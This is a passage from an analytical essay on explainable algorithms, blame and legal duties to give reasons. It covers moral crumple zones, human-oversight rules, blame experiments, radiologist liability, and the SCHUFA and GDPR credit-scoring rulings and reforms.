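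In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that it makes no sense to demand the impossible. People often don't know their own motives, so an appeal court checks whether a judge's stated reasons are acceptable, not whether they were the real ones. Babic and Cohen would welcome a judge who could reliably report her real reasons, because appeals would work much better. An interpretable model can reliably show how it reached a decision, so it is fair to ask more of models than of judges.

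This answer works against the explanation bank if a readable model would have done the job. If no readable model is accurate enough, the alternative may be to go back to loan officers, who can't reliably give their real reasons either. An auditor can run the same application through a network a thousand times with different addresses, whereas an officer would soon notice. But an applicant can tell an officer about the factory, and the officer might change her mind. An officer's prejudice affects only the files she handles, while a fault in the network affects every applicant.

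Another defence of opaque models is that the real reason for a refusal doesn't matter as long as the bank can offer a good one. Babic and Cohen attribute this view to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who thinks a bank may justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score. They reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each stated reason is acceptable on its own, but together they hide discrimination. A bank that justifies its refusals this way could do something similar by accident. An applicant's debts might be a legitimate reason to refuse her, but not if the bank lends to other people with the same income and debts.

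### Reasons the applicant can use

The applicant herself needs to know the real reason. Buijsman lists several arguments for explanations that don't depend on whether they make decisions more accurate. One of these, which Vredenburgh made in 2022, is that people need explanations to advocate for themselves. At the tree bank, the applicant can point out that she was a student and never worked at the factory. At the network bank, she has nothing to argue against. At the explanation bank, she may spend weeks gathering evidence about her debts, which would not correct the mistake.

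A loan applicant also needs reasons to help her plan. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes an argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfaro that people can't make long-term plans if an opaque bureaucracy can upset their plans with decisions they can't reverse. A counterfactual explanation seems to solve this problem. If the applicant learns that she would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt, she knows what to do.

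Pamuk thinks this help has drawbacks. The applicant has to take the advice on trust, because it doesn't tell her whether the model's reasons were any good. It also makes the refusal look like her responsibility. She might spend two years paying off £5,000 to make up for a mistake in the bank's model. In Pamuk's own, more serious example, a child-protection agency could use such explanations to tell parents that they must stop drinking or move house to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

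Pamuk would prefer authorities to justify the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards the public has set politically. This would help people hold the officials in charge responsible. She is writing about governments, but a bank could likewise say why its model uses past addresses and who approved their use. The bank with the neural network could do this without explaining the network's internal workings. Such a justification might not reveal the factory rule, so an applicant who wanted to challenge her refusal would still need someone to test the effect of her address.

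### Whether an explanation can support blame

Babic and Cohen argue that current after-the-fact explanations can't support any judgement of blame, because blame depends on why someone acted. They imagine a doctor who orders unnecessary tests to make more money. One of the tests happens to find a tumour, so the patient is better off, but the doctor still deserves blame.

They compare explanation software to a clerk who doesn't know why a judge refused a prisoner parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, sees that everyone who got parole had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner he was refused because he lacked one. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk could just as easily have given that as the reason. Software that imitates a black box has the same weakness. People who blame the system for the reported reasons may be blaming it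 for something it never did. They may also fail to blame it when they should. The explanation bank's talk of income and debts, for example, may calm an applicant who has good cause to be angry.

Babic and Cohen assume for this argument that people can properly resent algorithms. That is doubtful, since a network that predicts defaults has no attitude towards the applicant. But people can resent the bank's staff instead, and the evidence about them is in emails, minutes and test reports. Even an unreliable explanation can then matter because of how staff responded to it. If the software had repeatedly listed past addresses as the main reason and the directors had ignored this, that would be evidence of indifference. Here it listed income and debts, which counts slightly in the officer's favour.

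Babic and Cohen's argument, like Rudin's case against explained black boxes, applies mainly to explanations that imitate the model. Running the network itself again with only the applicant's address changed would show whether the address had changed the decision. If it had, she could reasonably blame a bank that had never run this test.

Babic and Cohen would make interpretable models the default and allow an opaque one if there is evidence that it suits the task better. For decisions such as allocating organs or sentencing offenders, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for reasons that people can see. Under this default, the bank with the neural network could not use opacity as an excuse unless it had compared its network with interpretable models before it refused anyone.

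## Who gets blamed: developers, human reviewers and the people judged

After a harmful decision, journalists, employers and jurors often blame someone before anyone has worked out who knew what. Whether a person deserves blame depends on what they knew and controlled, but they may be blamed because they were closest to the harm or signed the decision letter.

### A plane crash and the moral crumple zone

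*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had limited control over the system. The term comes from the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash so that it absorbs the force and protects the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, and the people who designed or bought it may escape scrutiny.

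One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. The plane was a highly automated Airbus. Its computers normally block any move by the pilot that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. The accident unfolded like this:

1. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Airbus knew about this problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but nobody had yet replaced them on this plane.
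2. Without a reliable airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The protection against stalling switched off too.
3. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose, and the plane began to stall. He should have lowered the nose.
4. The two pilots then moved their sticks in opposite directions. The controls gave neither of them any feel for what the other was doing.
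5. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot did the right thing and lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.
6. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the water.

French investigators cited a combination of causes, including the frozen sensors, the feedback the pilots received, their training and their responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN, for example, mentioned the known sensor problem only in the second half of its story.

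Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in planes that pilots mainly monitor, and research shows that skills fade when automation takes over. The rules also made the pilots easier to blame. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under these rules, the autopilot on Flight 447 had worked, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

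Some operators escape blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician rapidly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine could deliver a dose while displaying an error that suggested it hadn't, so the technician would deliver another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could detect the fault only through patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

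### A caseworker who approves a score

Suppose a welfare office buys a model from a consultancy to score claimants for risk of fraud. Like Rotterdam's model, it has a flaw that makes any comment on a claimant's file, even praise, raise her score. The office's director decides that caseworkers should spend ten minutes on each file and approve or reject every investigation themselves.

A caseworker sees a score of 82 out of 100 and approves an investigation. The office suspends the claimant's benefits, she falls behind on her rent, and it turns out she had done nothing wrong. Her score was high partly because someone had once noted that she was always punctual. A newspaper prints a letter signed by the caseworker.

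The caseworker is in much the same position as the pilots. She took the last step before the harm and had formal authority over it, but the screen didn't show her what had gone wrong. Neither the consultancy nor the director signed the letter, but both had more control over the outcome than she did and probably deserve more of the blame. The consultancy chose to treat all comments alike, and the director chose to allow ten minutes per file.

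A small decision tree would change how much blame she deserves, as well as how much she might receive. If the path on her screen had included "comment on file: yes", she could have asked what the comment said. If she had time to ask and didn't, she would deserve some of the blame. The director could also unfairly blame her by saying that the rule was in front of her, when she had no time to think about it. But the tree would also be evidence against the consultancy, because anyone could see that the consultancy had left an absurd question in the model.

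If Elish is right about timing, a caseworker is most likely to be blamed after a single shocking case, such as the death of a child whose family she decided not to investigate. When a model wrongly flags thousands of people over several years, reporters have more time to find out who bought it and why. But this is a guess based on a few accidents. Elish shows how the press and public assigned blame in those cases, but doesn't measure how often they get it wrong.

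### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers that do so. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

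Green's argument runs as follows:

1. Policymakers worry that an algorithm may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid.
2. They allow agencies to use it anyway, provided that a person oversees each decision.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.
4. The rule therefore reassures everyone while leaving the faults in place.
5. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency's leaders and the developer can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing it.

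The fourth step is that a rule meant to protect people can legitimise a bad system. Green's example is a case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has a purpose only if it changes some sentences, and that it must then be good enough to justify those changes, because the judge's discretion doesn't improve the score.

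For the fifth step, Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit. Police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had matched him, although the match was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system all blamed the officers who had used it. So did the chief of police, who said on television that the failure was "a horrible investigation" and not facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had put it into use.

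Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. The match they were given was plainly wrong, so they may well have deserved their punishment. But Green is troubled that only the officers were blamed. He considers the chief and the companies more responsible, since no amount of care by a detective could make such a system suitable for police work.

Agencies can also take credit for an algorithm while disowning its errors. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When people criticised the algorithm, the service called it only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

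Leaders and developers sometimes shift blame this way, but these examples don't show that oversight rules usually let them succeed. In Amsterdam, the official in charge stopped the Smart Check pilot after bad test results and answered for it himself. The Detroit chief kept his system despite an equally damning error rate, so publishing an error rate doesn't by itself make leaders take responsibility.

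### Information, time and authority

A defender of oversight can reply that these failures come from bad oversight. Policies that ask for meaningful involvement mostly agree that reviewers must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves. They also need time to do this. The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many wrong scores, came close to meeting these conditions.

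Green mentions the hotline but doubts that other agencies can easily repeat its success. Many reviewers already have authority and use it badly. In several parts of the US, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations haven't reliably helped reviewers find errors, and training reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it.

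He also objects that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This objection is strongest when the reviewers and the algorithm have the same information. Hotline staff could help without being better at predicting, as long as they had information about the family that the algorithm lacked or noticed that a score made no sense given the file. A welfare caseworker has a similar advantage if allowed to phone the claimant, but not if the score is all they see.

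The conditions that make oversight work also make it fairer to blame the reviewer when oversight fails. A caseworker who had the full file, an hour to read it and a manager who accepted overrides has little excuse for approving an absurd score. If the office gave her none of these, blaming her only protects the office.

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but before an agency used an algorithm for important decisions, he would require it to publish a written justification, including evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. Under this rule, the director of the welfare office would have had to show beforehand that caseworkers could find errors in ten minutes, and her written justification would be evidence against her if they couldn't.

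### How an explanation might shift blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that after-the-fact explanations could move blame from developers to the algorithm or to the person judged, even though explanations are supposed to help people trace a bad decision back to whoever caused it.

The first part of their argument uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which people respond to the reasons behind someone's conduct. When an algorithm's decision comes with the explanation "we refused you because of your debts", the algorithm seems to have reasons, so people may treat it as an agent they can blame. Explanations can also make a system look more capable, and people tend to blame those who seem able to have prevented a harm. Most scholars think an algorithm can't deserve blame, so any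 blame directed at it would be wasted.

The second part concerns counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what would have changed the result. Lima and colleagues worry, as Pamuk does, that these explanations make it look as if the applicant controlled the decision, although she didn't choose the model, the cut-off or the inputs. They add that the developer, who decides what the explanation contains, benefits from this impression.

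Suppose the bank would have accepted the applicant if she had either less debt or a different postcode. Both counterfactuals are true, so the developer can have the refusal letter mention only debt without lying. The applicant may then blame herself, whereas she might have blamed the bank if the letter had mentioned her postcode. Lima and colleagues compare this to "dark patterns", deceptive designs that websites use to steer people into choices that don't serve them.

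They don't think developers always deserve all the blame, since deployers can misuse a system and applicants can game it. But they want the law to define each party's duties before anything goes wrong. They also prefer interpretable models to after-the-fact explanations, partly because building an interpretable model draws attention to the developer's choices. At the time, they had evidence that people blame algorithms and rely too much on explanations, but no direct test of whether explanations shift blame.

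### Three experiments on explanations and blame

Three of the same researchers then ran such a test in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). They gave 1,153 US residents short stories about harmful decisions by AI systems and asked them to rate, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and its deployer each deserved.

In the first experiment, 209 people read about a technology firm's AI system that rejected a job applicant called Taylor. Each person read one of three versions, chosen at random. In one, the system gave no explanation. In the others, its explanation was either that Taylor lacked the necessary experience or that she was a woman.

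The second experiment, with 406 people, used a hospital scenario. Taylor arrived with symptoms of a heart attack, and the AI system classed her as non-critical. It again gave either no explanation, an ordinary one or a sexist one. After eight hours she either saw a doctor and received medication or died. The third experiment, with 538 people, added stories about kidney failure and about an African American patient whom the system ranked lower because of race.

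Taken together, the experiments gave these results:

| What changed in the story | Blame of AI system | Blame of developer | Blame of deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation instead of none | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Discriminatory explanation | No clear change | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| Patient died | Small increase | Small increase | Largest increase |

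An ordinary explanation therefore didn't make the AI system a scapegoat, and it didn't help people trace the decision back to its developer. This is evidence against the first part of the 2022 argument, and equally against the hope that explanations make human responsibility easier to see. However, an earlier study that Lima and colleagues cite found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

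People's views about machines mattered far more to how they assigned blame than whether the machine gave an explanation. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave the AI system little blame, while those who accepted it blamed the system about as much as the humans. People who pointed to the machine's role also blamed the developer about a third of a point more than other participants did, after adjusting for differences between the stories.

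The content of an explanation did affect blame. In the hiring story, the three versions accounted for about 17% of the variation in how much people blamed the developer, mostly because people reacted to the sexist explanation. A developer whose system discriminates therefore has a motive to give a more innocent reason. The experiments support this part of the 2022 argument, which applies especially to after-the-fact explanations, because a developer who publishes a decision tree can't hide a question about sex.

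The experiments didn't test the argument about people who are judged. Nobody rated how much blame Taylor deserved, and the explanations didn't tell her how to get a different result. The experiments also left out the human reviewer. In every story, the AI system made the decision itself and the "user" was a firm or hospital, so the caseworker's problem needs different evidence.

### Radiologists before mock jurors

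Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered two imaginary malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants considered the radiologist more to blame if an AI system had found the bleeding. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said radiologists could fare worse in that situation than if they had used no AI.

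Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that in the team's later work, mock jurors were also less likely to find a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI's reading than for disagreeing with it. Jurors who were told how often the AI made errors were less likely to find the radiologist liable.

Jurors may be right to blame radiologists who reject a correct AI warning more than those who never had one, because a warning is a reason to look again. How much more depends on how accurate the warnings are. If half of the AI's alerts are false, radiologists have to dismiss many of them, and a juror who hears only about the one that was right will judge the dismissal too harshly. Telling jurors the error rate corrects for this without explaining how the AI works.

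The findings also suggest that the officials in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's essay, who let the machine's decision stand for fear of blame, have some reason to be afraid. A radiologist who knows how jurors react has a reason to accept doubtful alerts, even when that means further tests for healthy patients. Those patients would then be tested partly to protect the radiologist from blame.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, tested whether jurors also respond to how the radiologist works. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, every participant heard about a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it as abnormal, and judged it normal. In the other, the radiologist read the scan twice and still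 missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two.

This difference may well be deserved, since reading a scan twice shows more care even if the result is the same. But a hospital could require a hurried second reading mainly to impress a future jury. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices must weigh the extra time a second reading takes against the reduction in liability it should bring when a radiologist misses something. Patients gain nothing from a second reading unless it also helps radiologists find more bleeds.

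The universities and trade press describe changes to what the AI found, what jurors knew about its errors and how often the radiologist read the scan, but they don't mention any change in whether the AI explained its finding. Lima and colleagues' results can't show how an explanation would matter here, because their stories had no doctor who could accept or reject the advice. An explanation might affect how people judge such a doctor quite differently. Jurors might be harsher on a radiologist who dismissed an alert if a heat map had marked the spot where the patient was bleeding, but they might think the radiologist had good reason to ignore it if the map had marked an irrelevant part of the scan.

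## Legal duties to give reasons and to keep human review

Several laws give people a right to reasons, or to a decision by a human, without making them prove that anyone was at fault. A jury, by contrast, considers what a doctor should have done only after a patient is harmed. The main such law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Courts have worked out much of what the GDPR requires by deciding disputes about credit scores.

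### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards.

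Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself, but Article 22 doesn't list one among its safeguards, so lawyers long disagreed about whether this right existed.

Both rights depend heavily on the word "solely". If a loan officer reads the whole file, weighs the model's score against the other evidence and refuses the loan, the decision isn't solely automated, and the bank can argue that it doesn't have to explain the model's logic to the applicant. The bank could make the same argument, much less convincingly, if the officer signed forty refusals an hour without opening the files. A bank could therefore try to avoid both duties by employing someone to approve whatever the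 model decides. Judging by the experiments on overreliance, a reviewer might start doing this even if the bank didn't intend it.

### When making a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's largest credit agency. According to a law firm's client alert on Mondaq, it holds data on more than 68 million people, and few in Germany can rent a flat or get a phone contract or a mortgage without a SCHUFA enquiry. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes its scoring as statistical profiling that predicts how reliably people will pay their bills.

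SCHUFA used to argue that it only supplied a probability and that its customers made the decision. This left refused applicants with nobody to question, because the bank could point to a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could say that it had not refused anyone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the ruling means that an agency that automatically generates a probability can itself be making an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party relies decisively on that probability, for example to grant a loan. The party that has the model must therefore explain the score, even when a bank clerk passes on the result, if the score effectively settled the matter.

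The ruling applies equally to scores from decision trees and neural networks. It establishes who must answer for a score but sets no standard for the quality of the answer.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The second question reached the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency had said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her.

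In October 2019, an Austrian court found that this was not enough for CK to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
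- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor; and
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let CK check that this information was true, the expert also proposed that the agency add a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her first case. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not meet that standard. But an Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

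The agency couldn't rely on trade secrecy alone either. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a company that thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule normally denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the ruling made that rule unlawful.

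A bank with a small decision tree can meet this standard easily. The path to the applicant's leaf shows which data affected the decision, is short enough to understand, and is the procedure the bank actually applied. If the bank publishes the tree, the applicant can check the explanation without seeing anyone else's scores.

A bank with a large network can't comply by sending its weights, because they would be the kind of complex formula the court rejected. But it doesn't have to make the network readable. It can rerun the applicant's case with a different income or address and tell her how the result changed, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the bank reports the results honestly, this should satisfy the court's suggestion, at least for the inputs it tried. The applicant can't check the answer herself, so she depends on an expert or an authority with access to the network.

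Adding explanation software may help or hurt. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A letter that attributes a refusal to income and debts when the network relied on a past address breaks that requirement, even if it is clear. Even a correct Shapley calculation can fail to make a decision intelligible, as happened when one attributed only a small share of the refused applicant's score to her postcode.

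Duties to give reasons are particularly hard to meet with language models, because the reasons a model writes may omit what influenced its output. In a 2026 draft on explanation, the Dutch data protection authority doubted that opaque language models can comply at all. That doubt is reasonable if a company offers the model's written reasons as the explanation. A company that tested the effect of each input over many runs would have a better case that it complies.

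### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both CJEU rulings to four people who had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of the cases. In October 2023, a man received a letter listing every score that SCHUFA had sent to companies about him in the past year. Each came with a rating and a probability that he would meet his obligations. For enquiries from the same bank, that probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why.

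An appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell a man the weights of the most influential criteria and to explain how informative his score could be to a lender. The Federal Court set that order aside and sent the case back. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him. The Federal Court held that he was entitled to a fuller explanation only if another company had relied decisively on the score in making, carrying out or ending a contract.

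This could have made the right almost worthless, because a refused customer can't see how a bank reached its decision. The court therefore eased the burden of proof. The customer has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a decision against her followed at around the same time, which is less than several German appeal courts had demanded. A court will then presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on this. SCHUFA can't do so merely by pointing to the banks' own legal duty to check creditworthiness, since that duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

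If the man proves his case, the 2023 letter was inadequate. In it, SCHUFA had rated groups of data, such as his past payment problems and the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" downwards. According to Pfitzer, the court wants SCHUFA to explain how it reaches those ratings and how it weighs the groups against one another. SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely different scores for the same person, but it doesn't have to disclose the complete formula.

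Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA welcomed the judgments. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* argues that SCHUFA's claim of success is too simple, because the court accepted that consumers may be entitled to explanations and made their cases easier to prove.

The main weakness of the right, as the court interprets it, is that it comes too late for someone who wants to find a mistake before she applies for a flat. At that stage she can get a copy of her data, but not this fuller explanation. SCHUFA also used to calculate a "base score" for consumers, which it says it never sent to companies. If that is true, the court's reasoning gives nobody a right to an explanation of that score. A bank that published a decision tree would go further than the GDPR requires, by letting people check their position before they applied.

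### A new German law on scoring

The German parliament passed a more specific law in April 2026. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) adds a Section 37a on scoring to the federal data protection act, effective 20 November 2026. The section covers credit agencies, as well as companies that score people's future behaviour to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them, so it also applies to a bank that builds its own model.

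The section bans several inputs to such scores, including age, sex, name, address data, payments into and out of bank accounts, data from social networks, and the sensitive categories that the GDPR already protects, such as health and ethnic origin. Any other personal data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method.

The mortgage tree with a question about postcodes would break this rule, and so would a network that received postcodes. Anyone could see the violation by reading the tree or a list of the network's inputs. The ban is therefore about as easy to enforce against a network as against a tree, as long as the authority gets a truthful list. Substitutes for postcodes are harder to detect, because an input that the law allows may still reveal where someone lives, and neither a list of inputs nor a quick look at a tree will necessarily show this.

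People can also demand four kinds of information about their scores. How well a company can provide them depends on its model:

| What the company must disclose | Points-based score | Small tree | Large network | Network with after-the-fact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The personal data and criteria used | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its list of inputs | Yes, from its list of inputs |
| The relative weights of the most influential criteria | Yes, from the points | Only in summary | Not directly | An estimate that depends on the method |
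| How much the score can tell a lender | From test results | From test results | From test results | From test results |
| The scores and who received them | From records | From records | From records | From records |

Only the second duty depends much on whether people can read the model, and it suits a points-based score better than a tree. In the three-leaf tree built from the imaginary bank's old loans, repayment size affects the decision only for applicants with late payments. The bank could calculate an average weight for the repayments question, but an applicant would learn more from her own path through the tree. For a network, the bank would have to choose among explanation methods that often disagree.

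The new duties in Section 37a don't depend on a refused contract, as Reuters points out. This should remove the largest obstacle that the four claimants faced. The section also requires companies to disclose the weights of the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" and the score's *Aussagekraft*, or informative value. The Federal Court had just held that the GDPR gives no right to information about a score's informative value, and Section 37a now supplies that right. But the court had also criticised the expressions "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* as too vague for a court order against SCHUFA, so people who sue under Section 37a may still have to specify how many criteria they mean and what evidence of accuracy they want.

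A person can contest a decision based on a score, give her side and have a human decide. The GDPR's safeguard for automated decisions based on a contract or consent is only a right to "human intervention", which a company might interpret as having an employee glance at the screen.

### SCHUFA's score with 12 criteria

SCHUFA changed its method before parliament passed the law. On 17 March 2026, it introduced a score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 data attributes. The new score is a sum of points, up to a maximum of 999, and consumers can recalculate it without knowing statistics. They can also see their data and score in a free online account. SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first fully transparent one.

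The Mondaq alert gives part of the calculation. Someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who had a problem but has since settled the debt gets 100 points at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two years. A woman who settled a debt 18 months ago can therefore work out that she still gets 129 fewer points than she would with no record of payment problems, and that she will regain 17 of them in another six months. If a debt remains unsettled, SCHUFA does not calculate a score.

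People can also see how SCHUFA treats ordinary behaviour and object to it. Under the old method, each credit enquiry counted separately, so someone could lose points for comparing offers from five banks. SCHUFA now counts enquiries within 28 days as one.

This is an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends, used by a company whose scores affect most adults in Germany. European law may have forced SCHUFA to give up a black box. The Mondaq alert presents the reform as a response to the CJEU's rulings, and SCHUFA said explainability was one of the four principles it had followed. The German government was also planning stricter rules on scoring by January 2026, so SCHUFA had reason to expect them.

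But neither ruling required a score with few criteria, or one that consumers could recalculate. The court had asked for an intelligible explanation, and SCHUFA could have tried to write a better one for its old model. It is doing so for some scores. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*, which relays a report in *Der Spiegel*, says that SCHUFA will keep using separate scores for particular industries and individual clients until the end of 2028 at the latest. From 20 November, consumers will get additional information about these scores, including the data used, the most heavily weighted criteria and a measure of how good the forecasts are.

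A legal duty to explain can make a simple model attractive, since SCHUFA can explain 12 criteria once and let people add up their own scores. The law still lets companies keep a complicated model and explain it separately. One company's decision also can't show how much of the change came from the law and how much from years of bad publicity.

The old scores also create a practical problem. Until SCHUFA retires the old models, a consumer may correctly recalculate her new score and find that it is good, while her phone company refuses her because of an older industry score. She then needs an explanation of the score the company received, which is harder to understand than the new one.

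Recalculating a score doesn't show whether its points are fair or accurate. A consumer can check that SCHUFA gave her 135 points, but not whether 135 is the right number, because that depends on past data about other people. In July 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records for developing its models, which it had not mentioned to people who asked for their data. SCHUFA said it needed the records to develop scoring methods scientifically, and announced in October that it would include them in its answers to such requests. In questions to the government published by the Bundestag (2026), members of parliament argued that the new score leaves structural problems unsolved and people still dependent on assessments that are hard to follow.

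The reform would be stronger evidence for Rudin's view of accuracy if an independent tester compared the old and new scores on the same borrowers. There would be little reason to keep the old scores until 2028 if the new one were as good, but if it were much worse, some people who would have repaid their loans might be worse off because the score was made easier to explain.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

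American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, and their duty applies whether or not a computer decided alone. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet the required score or its internal standards.

If the lender used a scoring system, the official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to be factors that the system scored. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, even if she can't tell from it whether she has lived in her home too briefly.

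The commentary suggests two ways to select reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Either method works well for a model that gives points for each factor. With a decision tree, the lender can take the reasons from the applicant's path through the tree, leaving out any condition that made no difference.

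A large network does not assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs another method, such as SHAP, to divide up the score. If the lender then reported only the factor with the largest share, it could leave out one that would have reversed the decision, such as the postcode in the three-input network. The lender could reduce this risk by testing each proposed reason on the network before sending the letter.

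American applicants get less detail than the CJEU said CK was entitled to, but they don't first have to prove that a score was decisive. A duty to list a few factors is also easier for a neural network's owner to meet than a duty to explain how the network used them.

### Uber and the right to a human decision

A company that gives good reasons for its automated decisions can still break Article 22. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending and deactivating drivers through unlawful automated decisions. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and Uber has appealed.

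Detecting fraud may require a complicated model, but a decision tree with one question could suspend drivers with low ratings. Any driver could understand the reason for his suspension and check his rating, which may help him argue his case. But a simple rule does not provide the human reviewer that Article 22 also requires. The driver would still need a person who could hear that passengers had marked him down because of a road closure, and who had the power to restore his account.

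The appeal could change the outcome. The courts may also have to consider how much a human reviewer must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline did much more than briefly confirm a result. If a brief confirmation were enough, Uber could comply by employing people to press a button, and drivers would be little better off.

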